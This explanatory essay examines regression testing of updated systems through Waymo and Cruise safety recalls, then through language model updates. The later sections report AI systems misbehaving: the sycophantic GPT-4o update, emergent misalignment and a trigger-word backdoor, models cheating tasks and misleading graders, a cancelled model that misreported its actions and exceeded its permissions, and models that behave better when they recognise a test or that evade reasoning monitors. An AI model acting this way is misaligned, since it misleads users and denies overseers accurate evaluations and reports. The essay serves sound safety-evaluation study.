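If there is a 50% chance that a system has a fault, and a search would find that fault with probability $q$, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 37.5% when $q$ is 40%, but to about 9% when $q$ is 90%. Developers can estimate $q$ by running the search on older versions with known faults or on versions with deliberately planted faults, although a retrained network's faults may be harder to find. If the fault involves an object or a rule missing from the simulator, $q$ is zero, and the chance stays at 50% however long the search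 runs.

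## Which faults reached the road after pre-release testing?

Waymo's recall filings are the most detailed public record of faults that got past a developer's tests and appeared in traffic. American law requires companies to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. They have to explain what the defect is, when they learned of it and what they did about it. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates the software itself, so its recalls seldom bring a car into a workshop, and it has often finished the repair before it files.

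### How an update made cars pass school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign, called a stop arm, that swings out from the side. Drivers generally have to stop when they see these signals and wait until the bus driver turns them off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive on before the signals were off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the bus's flashing lights to clear the path.

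Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had folded back its stop arm. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the event through its own fleet monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events, identified the mechanism and wrote a fix. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release it as a hotfix, ahead of the normal release schedule. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

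This is a regression in the strict sense, because the old version stayed behind the bus and the new one didn't. It is also hard to find by testing components separately, because it appeared only when the new prediction method and the features for making way worked together in a car that had stopped for a school bus. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate than the old one on average, and the features for making way had caused no such trouble before.

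A stored test could have exposed this fault only if it led the software to classify the car as blocking the bus, and kept running until the bus folded back its stop arm. The car would have passed a test that ended once it had stopped for the bus. It would also have passed a longer test in which nothing triggered that classification.

Ordinary test driving would have been a slow way to find this fault, whereas a simulated bus stop with the right conditions takes a minute or two. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet covered about 15 million miles during the seven weeks in which the 12 citations occurred, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. At the citation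 rate, a developer would have needed nearly four million miles of driving for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event.

The August release may not explain every violation. Atlanta's schools counted nine between May 2025 and January 2026 (Education Week, 2026), a period that starts three months before the release. NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports about a car in Atlanta. The car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

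### The hotfix passed validation, and the violations went on

Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied two weeks later in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). It had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school.

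Those five violations are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. But Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, soon asked Waymo whether it had made an appropriate fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one in December. It considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

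Early that month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed, according to Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

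*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later events in detail. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arms out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates accidents, hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

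On this account, the hotfix could have worked as intended. Waymo designed it to stop the car from putting other vehicles' progress ahead of waiting for the bus, and nothing in the January report suggests that the car did that. A regression test for that fault could succeed every time while cars kept passing school buses for a different reason. In this case, part of the reason was a person's wrong answer, which a simulation of the car's software alone wouldn't include. A tester could add a wrong "No" to the simulation and check whether the car still waits when its cameras can see the lights.

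In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is much stronger evidence than the district's five violations, because by then every affected car should have had the new software. The number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell. It could have fallen even if most incidents came after the repair, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months and the period since the repair was much longer. NHTSA hasn't concluded that the repair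 failed, and Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Closed freeway lanes, three times

The freeway recalls are a harder test of whether a repair also works in new places, because cars entered closed lanes again after two updates.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. On 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo gives two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave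 too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

These 13 entries happened on only three days, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks. Like near-identical test runs, 13 correct drives past one closure are much weaker evidence than correct drives past 13 different closures.

The repair dealt with both causes. From 16 June, Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one. The company also improved its information about planned roadworks and let remote assistants do more to help a car that entered a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

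Eight more incidents involved closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new filing, 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

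California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide and filed the recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles that use the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these events. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent repair and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

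Most likely, the June repair didn't generalise. Engineers who repair a fault like this normally rerun the closures where it occurred, and Waymo is unlikely to have released software that still failed there. But closures differ in cone spacing, sign position, lighting and how much traffic blocks the view, so a version that handles the Phoenix ramps and the Bay Area lanes can still fail at another site.

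It is also possible that the repair worked and a later release brought the fault back. Or the cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, so that eight incidents were a lower rate per mile than 13 in the spring. The count starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after service began to resume. If no car entered a closed lane during those weeks, something probably changed in the autumn, but if Waymo only started counting in October, the fault may have been there all along. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars met and which software version was involved in each event.

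The November update also shows that a repair can aim to reduce how often cars encounter a hazard. Keeping cars away from closures reduces the number of failures even if the software recognises cones no better than before. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not help a car that meets a closure the company does not know about.

### When the car sees the hazard and drives on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect may cause a car to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

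The car had detected the hazard, so more pictures of floods in the perception network's training data might not have helped. The mistake was treating a lower speed as a sufficient response. An engineer who writes a pass criterion can make the same mistake, and rerunning the tests won't reveal it. If a test required the car only to detect the water and slow down, this car would have passed, and so would every later version that behaved the same way.

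Waymo responded on the same day by restricting where and when its cars drove, using weather controls and map changes. These restrictions, which depend on knowing where roads will flood, were an interim remedy, and in May NHTSA reminded the company that it still had to describe the final one. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

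The recall over gates and chains involved a weakness that Waymo already knew about. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing collisions with stationary objects, and soon listed seven with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates. The main update, released on 7 November 2024, reached the entire fleet by 26 December and made these collisions much less likely. The recall, filed in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles with the earlier software.

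Comparing a new version with the old one does little to catch a fault they share. If both hit a chain across a driveway, the new version passes because it has done no worse. A developer can release updates that pass this comparison for two years while its cars keep hitting chains. In its filing, Waymo doesn't separate the collisions caused by how the software detected the barrier from those caused by how it responded.

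### Rare sequences of events

Some failures depend on several things happening in an unusual order. In November 2026, on the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall over police officers who direct traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and a collision occurred. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed. A test library could easily include officers in full view and hidden pedestrians, but no officer who gives a signal and then disappears behind a truck.

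Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled software in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its cars, according to Campbell (2026), *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*. NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how driverless cars respond in emergencies. Smoke, like slanting sunlight, is difficult to test because a simulator has to reproduce its effect on each type of sensor.

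The most serious case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published in January 2024. Exponent found that one of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software didn't track her.

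Pulling over after a collision is usually right, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but here it was harmful. The rule was safe only if the car correctly identified what it had hit, and testers are unlikely to have included this situation in their scenarios. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, testers would have to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles without such a collision to rule out a rate in that range. California withdrew Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a human operator, and the California State Assembly still describes Cruise as the only company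 to have lost both.

### Did the suites contain a matching test?

Waymo doesn't say in its filings on school buses, gates, floods and the spring freeway entries whether its test suite included a situation like the one that went wrong. In all four, the field for the cause of the defect is empty or marked "not reported", though descriptions elsewhere in the forms partly explain it. The company also doesn't list the tests that the August release passed before it caused the school-bus violations. NHTSA asked for this information in December 2025, including all tests and simulations related to the behaviour and the metrics, criteria and results of each.

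The remedy depends on the missing information. If the suite had no test with a bus and an apparently blocked priority vehicle, the developer has to look for other gaps in its scenarios. If it had one and the car passed, the simulator or the pass criterion was wrong, and the car would also pass any new scenarios with the same flaw. If the car failed and the developer released the software anyway, the problem was the decision to release it.

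The table's middle column gives the most likely cause of each fault, based on the public evidence, and the last column describes a test that would probably have exposed the fault.

| Fault | Likeliest cause | Test that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Regression from an update | The car appears to block the bus, and fails if it moves before the stop arm folds back |
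| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote assistant, which the car followed | The assistant wrongly answers "No" while the bus lights are flashing |
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | Zone not recognised, or other hazards given priority | A coned-off lane with a second hazard beside it |
| Freeway construction, autumn 2026 | Repair that did not generalise | Closures that engineers had not used when making the repair |
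| Flooded road | Wrong judgment of what counts as safe | Deep water on a fast road, where the car fails unless it stops |
| Gates and chains | Known weakness, carried over between versions | A thin chain across a driveway, with any contact counted as a failure |
| Officer directing traffic | Probably a situation not represented | A truck hides the officer just after a signal to stop |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Probably not represented, with an unsafe default response | A person under the car after a crash, where the car fails if it moves |

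The tests in the last column are easy to identify after the event, but beforehand engineers would have had to choose them from an enormous number of others that seemed equally plausible. If the school-bus and flood tests were missing, those gaps are the least excusable, because stopping for a school bus is a basic traffic rule and floods are common in several cities where Waymo operates.

A test that looks only for collisions would also miss some of the faults. For example, a car that drives past a school bus without touching anybody would not add to the counts in Waymo's collision avoidance suite. Waymo's separate criterion on traffic rules is meant to catch this fault, but the company has published no test results for that criterion.

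### Safer on average

All these failures come from a fleet that appears to crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure Rivers repeats in the article on the November recalls. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, it put its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at a twelfth of the human rate.

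A study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers, published in 2025, shows how the company makes such comparisons. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of all operators, and divided them by the 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. They then calculated human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. The reduction is

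$$1 - \frac{\text{Waymo crashes per mile}}{\text{human crashes per mile}}$$

Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied.

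Waymo's own employees did this work, and matching the two groups of drivers takes judgment, since human drivers don't report every crash and don't drive the same mix of streets as Waymo's cars. But only very large errors in the comparison could reverse the differences, so there is good reason to prefer these cars to human drivers in their place. The recalls don't contradict this, since Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus and freeway filings and no injuries from the gates and chains.

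However, the crash figures cannot show whether a particular release is safe. They combine many software versions, and the 2025 study ends almost seven months before the August release. A strong record up to January could not show that the new prediction method was safe around school buses. The average can also improve while one behaviour gets worse. Suppose a fleet has 80 injury crashes in 100 million miles, two of them near school buses. An update prevents 15 of the other crashes but doubles those near school buses to four. The total falls by 16%, from 80 to 67, although the cars are now twice as dangerous to children getting off a bus. No statistical test would reliably detect a change from two crashes to four.

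Violations that don't end in a crash are more frequent than crashes, so they give an earlier warning, but they also need to be compared with human driving. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still. School Transportation News reports that the district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. If about 3,500 of those fall in the first half of the school year, Waymo's 24 violations were roughly 0.7% of them. Its cars therefore did worse than the average driver only if they made up less than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered one.

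## Does the same reasoning hold for updated language models?

Developers of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also retrain systems already in use and run stored tests before releasing the new version. These tests use stored prompts instead of concrete scenarios. For an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, each test is a whole task with its files and instructions.

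Much of the reasoning also applies to updated language models. Engineers can't determine the effects of retraining by inspecting the model's weights, and updates cause negative flips. The arithmetic of clean runs is the same, so 10,000 acceptable answers to prompts drawn at random from real use put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them asked one question a week, that bound would still allow 150,000 bad answers a week.

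Realistic test inputs are easier to produce for language models than for driving, because a test prompt is the same kind of text that a user would type, while a driving simulator has to imitate cameras and wet roads. Deciding which prompts to store and which answers to accept is harder.

### No agreed domain, and an unreliable judge

A carmaker can exclude snow from the ODD. A general chatbot has no agreed equivalent, because its users come from all over the world and can type anything. Narrow products are more like cars. For example, an airline could limit an assistant to rebooking flights and test whether it declines everything else.

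The operational profile also shifts without any change to the model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of such requests and 0.1% of all others. If personal advice grows from 1% to 5% of use, the overall failure rate rises from 1.2 to almost 2 in 1,000, although the model would get the same test results.

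Time to collision can be measured, but deciding whether a reply to a distressed person was too agreeable takes judgement. Developers often leave that to another language model because people can't read so many replies. Suppose this grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the old version gives 100 bad answers in 10,000, the grader flags 80 of them and 198 good ones, 278 in all. If the new version gives 200 bad answers in 10,000, the grader flags 160 of them and 196 good ones, 356 in all. The number of flagged answers rises by only 28%, although the number of bad answers has doubled.

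People can misjudge results too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes looking through runs in which a grader had accused Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed faulty. But the numbers in those explanations differed slightly from those in the model's code, and the grader had been right.

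### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this version got through its tests. (Sycophancy is the field's term for telling users what they want to hear.)

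OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Waymo's school-bus fault also appeared only when two parts of the software worked together.

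The combined model did well in the offline tests, which are stored sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably pass such a trial because of its flattery.

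Expert testers also spend time talking to each candidate. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Others worried more about its tone and style. The instructions for hands-on testing did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good results from tests and users, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet turned that work into release tests. Yet OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged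 it. Matching each requirement in the Model Spec to a test would have made the gap obvious.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates. The new tests can show that sycophancy has not returned, but the rule about impressions is probably more useful for catching the next fault, since a tester can notice a problem that nobody has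 written a test for.

### Effects far from the training data

Developers who save effort by testing only the behaviour that an update was meant to change can miss serious problems in the model's other behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention.

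The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did. A suite of coding tests would have exposed the insecure code but not the hostile or dangerous answers.

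The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular marker word. Hostile or dangerous answers returned when the word was present. Without it, fewer than one in 1,000 answers to the selected questions was hostile or dangerous, so testers using a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably have found none.

The training data in these experiments were deliberately harmful, so the results don't indicate how often an ordinary update has such broad effects. Narrow training can also have broad effects that are good. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers working with OpenAI trained two models against a single type of covert behaviour, in which a model hides what it is doing, and then measured covert actions with 26 different tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and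 from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A developer can't predict from the training data which test results will change, for better or worse, so it isn't safe to rerun only some of the tests.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, test results led OpenAI to cancel an update. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and Reuters repeated the report. The Journal's article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), cites an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and at times used outside tools and services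 even where that might be unsafe.

The same training may have made the model more useful. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks. A more persistent agent will finish more jobs, but it may also be more likely to work around a restriction.

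Little is known about the criteria. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it reported its actions. The news reports don't give a threshold, the number of tests or the size of the decline. OpenAI can hardly have required that no result get worse, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though, in two tests, that model failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. As at Waymo, people seem to have weighed the results and made a decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the outcome but objects that a private company apparently made the decision alone.

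Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI now had tests for the behaviour that went wrong. This is good evidence that a gate can catch the kinds of regression its developers have thought to measure, but no evidence about other kinds. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have passed the same two evaluations.

### When a model recognises the test

Language models sometimes work out that they are being tested, which a driving network doesn't do even if it reacts differently to simulated images. The models may mention in their written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation and speculate about its purpose, and their behaviour can change as a result.

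Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does in use. If it fails in a share $p$ of real cases and recognises a share $r$ of the tests, then

$$\text{failure rate in the tests} = (1-r)\,p$$

If a model passes every test it recognises, an old version that otherwise fails 4% of the time and recognises a fifth of the tests will have a measured failure rate of 3.2%. A retrained version that otherwise fails 5% of the time and recognises three fifths of them will have a measured rate of 2%, so it scores better despite being worse. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the retrained version would recognise most of those too.

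An experiment by peralice suggests that this can distort a comparison between real versions. It used one task designed to tempt models into cheating, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the sentence, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, a drop of 23 percentage points. With it, the rates were 53% and 7%, so the update appeared to reduce cheating by twice as much. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

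Models don't always do better when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

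Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false purpose lowered it. This may explain why the added sentence affected Fable 5.2, since it revealed the test and also hinted at its purpose by mentioning agent behaviour.

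A release gate can therefore block an acceptable model or pass an unsafe one. A model that misunderstands the test may fail it and still behave acceptably in use, just as a car may fail in a simulator that is harder than the road and still drive safely. Retraining could then raise the score just by making the model better at guessing what testers want. Comparing the model with the old version doesn't remove the problem, because the two versions may guess differently.

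A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it has recognised a test. In the study of covert actions, o3 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases before the training and 4.5% afterwards, and the researchers think that growing awareness probably caused part of the improvement. Even if every one of those 4.5% would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only about a third of the drop in covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%. Awareness could explain more of the drop if o3 also recognised tests without mentioning them.

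Developers can look inside the network for signs that a model recognises tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety report published with a model. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, and suppressed it while the model ran. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so the interference alone probably did not cause the change. With the pattern suppressed, the model's rate of misbehaviour rose above the rates of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in normal operation. A ranking of versions can therefore depend on whether researchers suppress test recognition.

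The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so developers can rely less on that reasoning to tell whether it has recognised a test.

### Fresh tests and real conversations

A fixed, published test suite is easier for a model to recognize. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the test prompts, their answers and articles about them. A later version can then respond to a familiar fictional company or a typical temptation, such as an unguarded password file, even if nobody meant to train it on the test. Reusing a suite also makes its results less informative, because engineers adapt the model to it, as with driving scenarios.

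Keeping tests private prevents the first problem, as long as the prompts stay out of later training data. Writing new tests for each release helps with both problems. But a new test can still look artificial, for example if the office is suspiciously simple or the temptation is too convenient. The old version also has to take the new tests, as with newly found driving scenarios.

Tests can also be built from real conversations. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, engineers take conversations with a recently released model, remove identifying details and cut each one off before a reply. The candidate model writes the next reply, and graders check it for known kinds of misbehaviour. These conversations are much closer to a random sample from the operational profile than hand-written prompts are. OpenAI reports that the realistic context also seems to make the model significantly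 less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

The method has the same weakness as replayed driving recordings. The old model wrote the earlier replies, and the candidate might have taken the conversation in a different direction. A new version might flatter users a little in every reply and gradually make them more reckless, but a single reply that it adds to one of the old model's conversations may look harmless.

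Deployment simulation also finds only behaviour that is common enough in current traffic. A simulation of 100,000 conversations will probably miss a dangerous reply that occurs once in a million conversations. And if an update gives the model a new ability, the old conversations contain few requests for it. OpenAI therefore keeps targeted tests for rare behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, deployment simulation, and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour.

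Outsiders are starting to examine how good such tests are. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation Transluce announced a six-week pilot in which its staff would work at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the staff will study how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly).

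### When an update has to be tested again

Developers' formal rules on retesting grew out of concern about catastrophic misuse, so they depend mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds above which the company must reduce the associated risks before deploying a model. It applies to new frontier models and to smaller updates that turn out to be much more capable than expected. A change in how the company offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can also require a new assessment if the old one no longer fits. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

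Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training, had grown fourfold in risky areas. It also called for one when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Both rules would probably have missed the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's manner without making it dramatically more capable. They are poorly suited to narrow fine-tuning for the same reason. Training on the 6,000 coding examples took a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training, so it would not have crossed any compute-based threshold.

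More recent rules depend on the stage a model has reached. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training that uses reward signals) on a frontier model.

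Testing earlier can prevent harm that a test of the final version would come too late to stop. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do damage inside a company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.

Rules based on stages can also catch an update that changes only a model's personality, as long as the developer applies them to small updates as well as new models. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Developers can rerun stored prompts for every update, but long agent tasks and weeks of expert testing take too many resources to repeat each time. Developers who release often will be tempted to carry over the results of these larger tests from the previous version.

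## What else does a safety argument for an update need?

A developer who carries old results over to a retrained system needs a reason to think each one still holds, and new evidence where there is no such reason. A safety case sets out both. One example is the car that engineers retrained because it often missed motorcycles at dusk. Suppose its fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, and the old version causes one failure, meaning a collision or a dangerous near miss, per 100,000 trips. These figures are invented.

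### Evidence for one retrained car

The case starts with an account of what changed. It lists the new training pictures, any change to the training procedure, the parts of the network that stayed frozen, and how engineers compressed the network for the car's computer. It also notes whether the simulator or the map changed in the same month. This account doesn't prove any of the four claims about an update, but old evidence can't be reused without it.

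No such list can show how the car will now drive, so engineers should add predictions. They might predict that the car will detect motorcycles earlier at dusk and that the gaps it accepts when changing lanes will stay the same. If tests then show that it accepts shorter gaps, the engineers understood the change less well than they thought, and they should trust the rest of the old evidence less.

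The fixed suite supports the claims that known faults have not returned and that the new version does no worse on its tests, as long as the hazard still arises in each test and engineers compare the results case by case.

The developer needs a sealed random sample of recent driving to support the claim about the failure rate in use. If the car handles 30,000 scenarios from this sample without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000 situations, at least for situations that the developer can reproduce in the simulator and judge with the pass criteria.

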